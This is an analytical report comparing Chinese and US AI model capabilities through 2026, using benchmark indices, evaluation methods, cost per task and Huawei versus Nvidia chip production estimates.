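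Kimi K3 came out just after that comparison. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a clear improvement on GLM-5.2 and a wide gap to the leading models. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and K3 produced no full exploits, while the strongest models averaged 20. Although the sample is small, a model with a true success rate above about 7 per cent would be unlikely to produce no full exploits in 41 tasks.

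On the 32-step main range, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest US models did so in six and seven.

These results don't contradict the lag of four to seven months, because a backward-looking lag can shrink while the newest US models pull further ahead. UK AISI had warned that its finding did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. UK AISI and CAISI gave no lag in months for K3. Their overall cyber estimate for the model is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than for the other models.

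### How the testers set up the models

A score also depends on the instructions a model gets, the program that gives it tools, the number of tokens it may use and how long it may think. Elicitation is the testers' term for the effort to bring out everything a model can do, and differences in elicitation can be larger than the gap between countries. On version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on the lowest effort setting and 58 on the highest, which cost ten times as much per task. The best Chinese model scored 46, which is 11 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on its lowest setting and 12 points behind it on its highest.

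Moonshot's comparison was uneven in this respect. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, says that a third party tested Claude Fable 5 and that the results may include "fallback" output, presumably from a substitute model. Tabbit's *nxcode coding agent evaluation*, a review for software teams, adds that the coding results come from several agent programs, including Moonshot's Kimi Code and Anthropic's Claude Code. A difference of a point or two therefore can't be credited to the model alone. Using different programs isn't necessarily unfair, though, because a model may do its best work in its own maker's program.

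Government testers are more likely to underrate the Chinese models. AISI thinks its setup slightly understates what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. CAISI followed DeepSeek's recommended settings, but it ran every agent test through one generic program with a fixed token budget. It says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' for reasons like these.

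A fixed token budget is hardest on models that write a lot, such as K3. It produced about 130 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, against a median of about 63 million, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). AISI checked whether its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt mattered for the models it had tested. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same US models as before.

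Artificial Analysis, by contrast, lets a reasoning model write as much as its developer permits. K3's long answers therefore did not lower its score when Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 57 and Fable 5 at 60 in July. They would matter to someone short of chips or time. K3 was the slowest model in the speed comparison in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, although running the whole suite cost 57 per cent less with K3 than with Fable 5.

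The joint cyber test of K3 helped the US side because the testers switched off the safeguards that make US models refuse such work. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but the public only gets versions with the safeguards on.

### Models that labs have not released

Published lags are measured between release dates, but a lab may hold back a finished model for weeks or months. If US labs wait longer than Chinese labs, the published lag understates the gap in what the two countries can build. The error equals the difference between the two delays, and outsiders rarely know either one.

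Anthropic provides the best-documented case. It released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public on 9 June 2026, two months after launching Mythos Preview. Fable 5's ECI score of 160 is almost the same as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. So the United States reached this level either in June or up to three and a half months earlier, if the model Anthropic's staff had in February was the same one. The choice of date doesn't change K3's lag, because K3 scored below both models, but it will affect the lag calculated for the first Chinese model to reach 160.

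In July scaling01 also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. By 4 September both companies' new models were on the index, where Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and put GPT-6 Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The July comparison therefore came just before a round of US releases, though this doesn't prove when training ended. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month to the true gap.

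Whether to correct for any of this depends on what the forecast is about. Released models are the right measure of what a company or a criminal can use today. Release dates are a poor guide to what each country's labs can build, and on that question the July figures probably overstated China's position.

### Did Artificial Analysis tilt its index?

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one. (Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, but Artificial Analysis already classed it as open.) Changing the index doesn't change the models, so at least one version gives a misleading impression of the gap.

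Version 5 differs from its predecessor mainly in giving more weight to tests with private questions or answers and to long agent tasks. The private tests now carry 60 per cent of the weight, up from 45 per cent in version 4.3, as Artificial Analysis reported in September, and about 20 per cent in the summer. Four tests of long agent tasks make up 55 per cent of the new index, according to Huxiu. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 programming tasks, and its grading reflects whether the software's maintainers would accept the model's change. Another, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 scientific research tasks, and a model passes a task only if it passes every check.

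The redesign was arguably unfair. Artificial Analysis chose the new tests when it already knew how Chinese models scored on the old ones. It dropped SciCode and AA-LCR, two tests on which K3 had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Moonshot. It also made CritPt, a physics test, harder by removing 30 questions that seven frontier models had answered correctly every time, which widens the gaps between scores. Claude Opus 5.5 leads K3.1 Pro by 16 points on the remaining 40 questions. If both models would also get the 30 removed questions right, the lead on all 70 would be 9 points.

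However, Artificial Analysis had announced its direction in advance. In early September it said that it wanted to prevent gaming, was dropping a saturated test, and would increase the private share again in version 5. It also kept Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model. Some US models also did poorly on the new programming test, FrontierCode. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7 per cent, almost the same as K3.1 Pro's 25.5 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

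Both 杨 and Huxiu give private questions much of the credit for exposing scores that labs had inflated by preparing for public tests. To check this against the published results, the table splits the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro by test, multiplying the score difference on each test by that test's weight. The classification of tests as public or private comes from Artificial Analysis's current methodology page.

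| Test | Weight | Questions or answers | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Public | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Public | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Private | 46 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | Private | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | 50% | Mixed | | | About 0.5 |

Two public tests account for almost seven of the 12 points, and the two private tests for fewer than five. So secrecy can't be the main reason that the gap is so wide. Another change in version 5 points the same way. Artificial Analysis removed the public questions from its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, along with some that had become too easy, and models' scores fell by only two points on average. (It changed other questions at the same time, and it doesn't give the drop by country.)

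All four tests are difficult, and two of them consist of long tasks. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In Moonshot's own results, K3 was about ten points behind Fable 5 on the original exam. Even without Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, K3.1 Pro would still trail by about 7 points, more than twice the gap on the old version.

Bias from the graders could matter only a little here, even though Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges and none from China. Of the four tests with wide gaps, only FrontierCode, which accounts for about three points, leaves a judge much discretion. Automatic checks grade Terminal-Bench-Science, an official server grades CritPt, and the model that marks HLE-Diamond only compares each response with a known answer.

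The redesign favours US models mainly because it emphasises hard research questions and long tasks, which the best US models handle better. Artificial Analysis made that choice openly and had good reasons for it. Version 5 is the better guide for forecasting which country will automate research first, while the old 3-point gap may be closer to what a customer with ordinary requests would notice. Neither number measures change over time, and a trend line that runs through 27 October would show Chinese models falling nine points further behind overnight. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index that same day to track trends on one continuous scale.

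## What the measured gap has done since 2023

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The scores published with this finding end in December 2025, so they don't cover 2026, when most of the argument about parity took place.

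The lag has also varied widely around its average, from four months to 14. Some of that variation reflects only the timing of model releases, because the lag grows each day until a new Chinese model beats the previous Chinese best. The rest comes from periods when Chinese or US labs really did progress faster.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the rest of 2025

At the end of 2024, the best Chinese open-weight model was DeepSeek V3. It was level on the Artificial Analysis index with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model almost ten months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart of the lag between open and closed models. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The first such models had appeared only four months earlier. In February, R1 was almost level with OpenAI's o1 on Arena.

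R1 changed expectations more than anything else. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek's sudden fame wiped $1 trillion off US technology shares. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and was two to three months behind afterwards. His estimate for the period before DeepSeek doesn't fit Epoch AI's series, in which the lag never exceeded 14 months. But R1 confirmed DeepSeek as the leader of a lasting change in open-weight models. In October 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) described Chinese labs as still leading in open-weight models, and dated their lead to DeepSeek's releases of late 2024.

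R1 kept China close behind the US only briefly. It scored 139.3 on ECI. Eleven days after its release, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small model that scored 141.0, and in April OpenAI's full-sized o3 scored 146.8. DeepSeek's revised R1, released in May, four months after the original, scored 141.8, which left a gap of about 5 points.

Alibaba then closed most of the gap, though few people outside the field noticed. Its Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.8 in a later set of Epoch AI data, 1.6 points below xAI's Grok 4. That was the smallest gap in points for at least a year.

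Over the following months, Z.ai released GLM-4.6, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, and DeepSeek released two new versions of V3. Together these models raised China's best ECI score by less than a point, to 146.5. US labs raised theirs by almost seven points, to 154.2, with GPT-5 in August, Gemini 3 Pro in November and finally GPT-5.2 Pro in December. The gap grew from 1.6 points to 7.7 in under five months. The margins of error on single scores are as large as that change, but the older set of Epoch AI scores gives nearly the same result, with a gap of 2.2 points in July and 8.7 in December.

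Chinese progress resumed in January 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on ECI. GLM-5.1 reached 149.9 in early April and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 two weeks later. US scores rose about as fast. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after K2.6 and scored 159.4, which returned the gap to 7.8 points, almost exactly its December level.

The gap looked much smaller over the same months on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K2.5 scored 47 and GPT-5.2 scored 51. In February, GLM-5 scored 50 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

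### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This figure compares kinds of release over a few months, while the seven-month average compares Chinese and US models since 2023, so the two don't show that China almost halved its lag. The open group includes American models with downloadable parameters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and excludes Chinese models available only through a paid interface, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

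In early 2026 the difference between the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag hardly mattered, because the best open models were nearly always the best Chinese ones as well. By October it mattered a great deal. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, but Moonshot had not yet released its parameters. The best downloadable models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, were 26 points behind. MiniMax-M4, which joined K3.1 Pro at the top of the Chinese ranking in December, is also closed, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*. A forecast that treats the two lags as one quantity could now be wrong by a wide margin.

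### Near-parity in spring and summer 2026

Stanford's conclusion in April that the gap had "effectively closed" was the year's most quoted statement on the subject. The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the heading "Model Performance Converges at the Frontier". It based its case for convergence between the two countries on Arena ratings, in which the best US model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March. China Daily reported that models from the two countries had also swapped places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025.

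No Chinese model has ever led on ECI, and the gap there was unusually wide when Stanford's figures were current. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, it was 9.5 points, its widest between December and the end of April. The Arena and ECI results are compatible because Arena's voters compare answers to ordinary requests, which several labs could answer well by 2026, while ECI draws on many tests that good models still fail. The verdict was therefore reasonable for everyday chatbot use but much too broad as a statement about the strongest models.

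The gap on harder tests narrowed a few weeks later. On 16 June, Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points, while the best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, each had 44 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable, so the best model customers could use was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) put Z.ai's new model at 51, 11 points above its predecessor of the same size, with the largest gain in scientific reasoning.

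Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial publisher's research arm, found the same movement on LiveBench, a test that replaces its questions regularly. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap was 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The analysts attributed much of the narrowing to GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of the global ranking for agentic coding. These percentages come from a scale with a true zero, unlike Arena's, so they can't be compared with Stanford's 2.7 per cent.

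Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place with 57 points, three behind Fable 5 and one ahead of Opus 4.8. It also came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), which also reports that the number of labs with a model above 50 points rose from two to six in six weeks. Of the four that joined them, Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese, and SpaceXAI and Meta are American. Some of China's apparent catching up was therefore part of a broader rise in which other American labs also moved closer to the leader.

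K3 also did well with Arena's voters, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) and ranking above Opus 4.8 for text. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* concluded that America's commanding lead was gone, but its evidence was a little weaker than its headline. It described K3 as having caught up with models that had defined the US frontier "just weeks ago", which is a lag of weeks, and it expected GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 to restore some of the US lead.

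Others thought the gap was still several months. The analyst scaling01's ECI calculation put K3 about five months behind, and Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's direct competitor Anthropic, agreed in *Import AI 465* that K3 had shortened the gap, but found the model brittle in a way that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to well-known tests. He offered this as an impression, without measurements. K3's weaker results on private and unfamiliar tests are consistent with his impression and are better evidence for the same doubt.

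The main disagreement in July was about which measure to trust, because the lag was weeks on the Artificial Analysis index and months on ECI. The gap was smaller than in the spring on both.

### The autumn of 2026

Axios had argued that China had shown it could close the gap quickly, even if US labs pulled ahead again. The next three months tested whether US labs would pull ahead and whether China could quickly catch up.

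The US lead on the Artificial Analysis index first grew from three points to nine. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Kimi K3 still led the open models in early August with 57, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Artificial Analysis then revised its index. All the scores were lower on version 4.3, but the gap was still nine points. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored 44, according to the newsletter The Code.

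Moonshot then closed most of that gap. K3 had been nine points behind the leader on version 4.3 the month before, and by 27 October K3.1 Pro was three points behind on the same version. This is the best evidence for Axios's claim about speed, but it has received less attention than it deserves because Artificial Analysis retired version 4.3 that day.

Bloomberg Intelligence reported a similar low at about this time. The gap it measured fell from about 15 per cent earlier in the year to 9 per cent in May, and to around 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily, which carried the figure on 9 October, doesn't name the test. The May figure matches the earlier LiveBench series, so "the lowest on record" probably means the lowest in that series. If so, the smaller percentage on Arena in early 2025 doesn't contradict it.

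In the same newspaper article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, cautioned that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, which gives those skills more weight, appeared less than three weeks later. An October revision of V4.1 Flash, the model behind the record low, scored 32 on it, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

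After version 5 of the index put the national gap at 12 points, US labs released several strong models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the day after the index appeared. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57. By 8 December American companies held all top ten places, and Huxiu put the gap between the best models at 18 points.

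Artificial Analysis's model pages confirm both scores in that comparison, 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for MiniMax-M4. Huxiu says that China's best score rose by one point, from 46 to 47, while America's rose by seven. But M4 only tied with K3.1 Pro, which by then also had 47, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Artificial Analysis had meanwhile updated one of the component tests and was publishing scores on version 5.0.2. K3.1 Pro's extra point therefore looks like rescoring or rounding, which would mean that China's best result had not improved since October. Rescoring could also explain a point or so of the US gain, but not most of it.

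The labs trailing Moonshot made large gains in the meantime. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42, ten points more than GLM-5.3. M4 scored 28 points more than MiniMax-M3, and beat K3.1 Pro on two of the tests where Chinese models had been weakest. It passed 43 per cent of the scientific research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, against K3.1 Pro's 34 per cent in October, and scored 33 per cent on the programming test FrontierCode, against 25. K3.1 Pro stayed ahead on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.1, by 68 to 56.

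This pattern fits Gul's argument that Americans may be wrong to watch for a single Chinese company to overtake the leaders, since different Chinese companies could excel at different things. So far, the pattern makes only a small difference to the totals. If K3.1 Pro had M4's scores on the two tests where M4 is better, it would reach about 50 points, still 15 behind Fable 5.2.

The gap's increase from 12 to 18 points is based on two version 5 figures. January's gap of four points can't be compared with them because it came from version 4.0, and a model's score can differ widely between versions. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) reports that the model scored 55 on version 4.0 in early June. It scored 44 on version 4.1 eight days later, and 19 on version 5.

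### Price per completed task

Chinese labs had long offered nearly the same results at a lower price. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that three Chinese models offered intelligence comparable to leading closed models for between a half and a sixth of the price. By December this was no longer true of the strongest Chinese models.

Token prices are a poor guide here because some models need more tokens than others to finish the same job. Anthropic cut its token prices by 20 per cent with Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), yet the average cost of a task on the Artificial Analysis index rose from $13.04 with Fable 5.1 in October to $26.54 with Fable 5.2. M4's tokens cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5.2's, but M4 generated 143 million of them to complete the index, twice the median for comparable models.

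The table therefore uses cost per task. Tasks became longer and more expensive in version 5, so only models tested on the same version can be compared. The table lists each model's score first, then its cost per task.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Chinese model | US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 4.1 | GLM-5.2: 51, $0.46 | Claude Opus 4.8: 56, $1.78 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | GLM-5.2: 51, $0.32 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 51, $0.21 |
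| 17 July | 4.1 | Kimi K3: 57, $0.94 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59, $1.04 |
| Early December | 5 | MiniMax-M4: 47, $1.74 | GPT-6.1 Terra: 51, $0.96 |
| Early December | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47, $3.68 | GPT-6.2 Sol: 57, $1.01 |
| Early December | 5 | GLM-5.4: 42, $5.08 | GPT-6.2 Sol: 57, $1.01 |

In June GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level. It lost that position in July, when OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released models that cost less per task and scored at least as well. K3 impressed people by costing about half as much as Opus 4.8, but it cost only 10 per cent less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored two points higher.

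The advantage came back briefly among small models. After OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent on 31 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) still found DeepSeek's new V4 Flash about 60 per cent cheaper per task, with a score one point lower. One reason was that DeepSeek gave a discount of about 98 per cent on text the model had already processed, compared with 90 per cent across most of the industry.

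By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored higher than any Chinese model, for little more than half the price of M4. Chinese models remained far cheaper than the best American ones, since a task cost about 15 times as much with Fable 5.2 as with M4. But a buyer who doesn't need the best model has no reason to compare those two, because Terra's score falls between theirs and it costs less than either.

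Huxiu's conclusion from similar figures, that the Chinese price advantage has almost disappeared, is slightly too strong because its comparison leaves out small models, where the advantage had lasted longest and where much of the demand is. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter in the month to early October. But American companies were also competing in small models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 36 in November at a third of the cost per task, while DeepSeek's October revision scored 32. All these cost figures are based on what companies charge, which is weak evidence of which country can run a model more cheaply, because a lab short of chips may raise its prices and a lab with generous investors may sell at a loss.

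### Which movements appear on more than one instrument

The table puts the readings in date order. A gap can only be compared with others from the same instrument and version.

| Date | Instrument | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Arena | o1, about 1,406 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 6 points (0.4%) |
| 25 Jul 2025 | ECI | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | 1.6 |
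| 11 Dec 2025 | ECI | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 7.7 |
| Late Jan 2026 | Artificial Analysis 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | Kimi K2.5, 47 | 4 |
| Feb 2026 | Artificial Analysis 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | GLM-5, 50 | 3 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | 9.5 |
| Mar 2026 | Arena | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0, about 1,464 | 39 points (2.7%) |
| 23 Apr 2026 | ECI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |
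| May 2026 | LiveBench | Not named | Not named | 9% |
| June 2026 | LiveBench | Not named | Not named | 6% |
| 17 Jun 2026 | Artificial Analysis 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 16 Jul 2026 | Artificial Analysis 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 16 Jul 2026 | ECI | US record, about 162 | Kimi K3, 157 | About 5 |
| Sep 2026 | Artificial Analysis 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, 44 | 9 |
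| Sep 2026 | ECI | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Kimi K3, 157 | About 9 |
| Early Oct 2026 | Probably LiveBench | Not named | Not named | About 3% |
| 27 Oct 2026 | Artificial Analysis 4.3 | Not named | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| 27 Oct 2026 | Artificial Analysis 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| 9 Nov 2026 | ECI | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | Kimi K3, 157 | About 17 |
| Early Dec 2026 | Artificial Analysis 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

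The narrowing between spring and July 2026 is the best supported of these movements. It appears on the Artificial Analysis index, LiveBench and ECI, although on ECI the gap shrank by less than three points and was still about three times as large as in July 2025. The widening in late 2025 is also well supported. On ECI, the gap widened in the five months after July, and Arena's two readings show a larger gap in early 2026 than a year earlier.

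Measures of the gap disagree for September 2026. The gap grew on both ECI and the Artificial Analysis index after the new US releases, but Bloomberg Intelligence reported that it fell that month to the lowest level on its own measure. Moonshot's recovery in October makes the low figure more plausible. However, K3.1 Pro and V4.1 Flash are different models, and nobody can check whether the two results describe the same event without knowing which models Bloomberg Intelligence compared.

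Apart from the jump on 27 October, which came from the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, the most recent change in the gap was its widening in November. Both the Artificial Analysis index and ECI show the widening, but only the rise in the US record is well supported on both. Fable 5.2 raised that record by seven points on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index and by five on ECI. The ECI gap of 17 points uses K3's score from September, and a newer Chinese model would have needed a score of about 165 to keep the gap at nine. On present evidence, only the Artificial Analysis index supports the finding that Chinese labs did not respond to the November releases.

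## Measuring the gap in chips China can make

Chip production changes more slowly than model rankings, which can shift in a week, because a chip factory takes years to build and equip. Huawei is the best single indicator of China's progress in hardware because it sells more AI chips than any other Chinese designer. The figures below exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs import, smuggle or rent.

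### Chip against chip

Chipmakers state peak speed in petaFLOPS, or quadrillions of arithmetic operations a second. The figure depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Four-bit arithmetic is fast but imprecise, and helps most with running trained models.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2024 | Late 2026 | Early 2027 (planned) | 2025 | Late 2026 |
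| 4-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | No 4-bit support | 2 | About 4 | 13.5 | 35 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 96 or 144 | 288 | 288 | – |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 4 | 9.6 | 8 | 22 |
| Link to other chips, one way (TB/s) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 (2025 plan) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Chips in one fast network | 384 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 72 | 72 |
| Power (watts) | 700 | – | – | 1,200 | – |

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI, and the power ratings come from Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). The 960DT's memory figure comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). Its speed is estimated from 杨's *2026华为全联接大会* (2026), which reports that a system of 4,096 of these chips reaches 8,000 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate assumes that 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, as it is on the 950.

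The B300 does almost seven times as many 4-bit operations a second as the 950DT and has twice the memory bandwidth. The 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The gap in energy efficiency is smaller, with the 910C doing about half as much 16-bit work per watt as the B300.

Nvidia and Huawei report similar speeds for the links between their chips, but the figures measure different things. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's figure for its 8,192-chip SuperPoD is how fast each chip can send data into a shared network, where data bound for a distant chip may have to wait.

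Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is slower than its predecessor, the 910C, on some measures. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire takes this as a sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make good AI chips in quantity. Epoch AI more specifically attributes the lower speed to smaller logic dies. Each chip has two, but they are about 400 square millimetres each in the 950 and about 665 in the 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies. The 950's are probably smaller because SMIC's process produces too many defects for larger ones.

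In September 2026 Huawei brought its 960DT chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. This makes a widely used Epoch AI forecast out of date. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, based on 35 petaFLOPS for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 for Huawei's 950. If the 960DT arrives on time, Nvidia's lead over Huawei's best chip would be about nine times.

Epoch AI assumed that Huawei's 950DT would cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei's indicated price has since risen above $37,000. At that price, the B300 offers more than six times as much speed per dollar and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

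### From wafers to total output

A factory prints many dies at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Total output follows from two short formulas:

logic limit = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

output = performance per chip × the smaller of (logic limit) and (HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip)

Each term has a published estimate, though some are rough. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. The lower figure suits a calculation for 2026 because SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. Suppose Huawei gets 10,000 of those wafers a month, half of SemiAnalysis's upper estimate of what the Ascend line could need.

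A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. Yield falls exponentially as dies get larger, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect rate, a 400-square-millimetre die would yield 0.70^(400/137), or about 35 per cent, and a 665-square-millimetre die would yield 18 per cent. These estimates fit the yields below 50 per cent that Blablová and Rahman cite for SMIC.

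A wafer gives about 49 good dies, enough for 24 two-die chips. If a fifth of these chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, about 20 remain. At 120,000 wafers a year, the supply of logic dies limits output to roughly 2.4 million chips a year.

The memory limit is far lower. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC can supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 units of the 96 GB 950DT. Huawei partly avoids this limit by using other kinds of memory. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production by memory source. The last column converts each chip's rated speed into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it.

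| Memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained by the end of 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's total for Huawei is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s (the rows add up to slightly less because of rounding). It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would therefore make about four times as many chips, each nearly seven times as powerful on average, and the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would be 3.8 per cent of that of Nvidia's.

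The supply of HBM limits how many 950DTs Huawei can make. After the 950PRs take their share of the logic dies, enough remain for about 1.6 million more chips, nearly seven times as many as Chinese HBM can equip. Halving either the yield or Huawei's share of the wafers would still leave more dies than the available HBM could equip. With more wafers, Huawei could make more 950PRs, which need no HBM, but it designed that chip for the stage in which a model processes a request, and the chip's low bandwidth makes it a poor choice for generating the answer.

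If Chinese HBM supply doubled, Huawei could make another 240,000 950DTs. Its total output would rise to about a million H100-equivalents, or 4.4 per cent of Nvidia's. If the foreign HBM in the table also doubled, the share would reach 6 per cent, provided Huawei had enough dies. Chips with Chinese HBM alone would rise from 0.5 to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output if the Chinese supply doubled.

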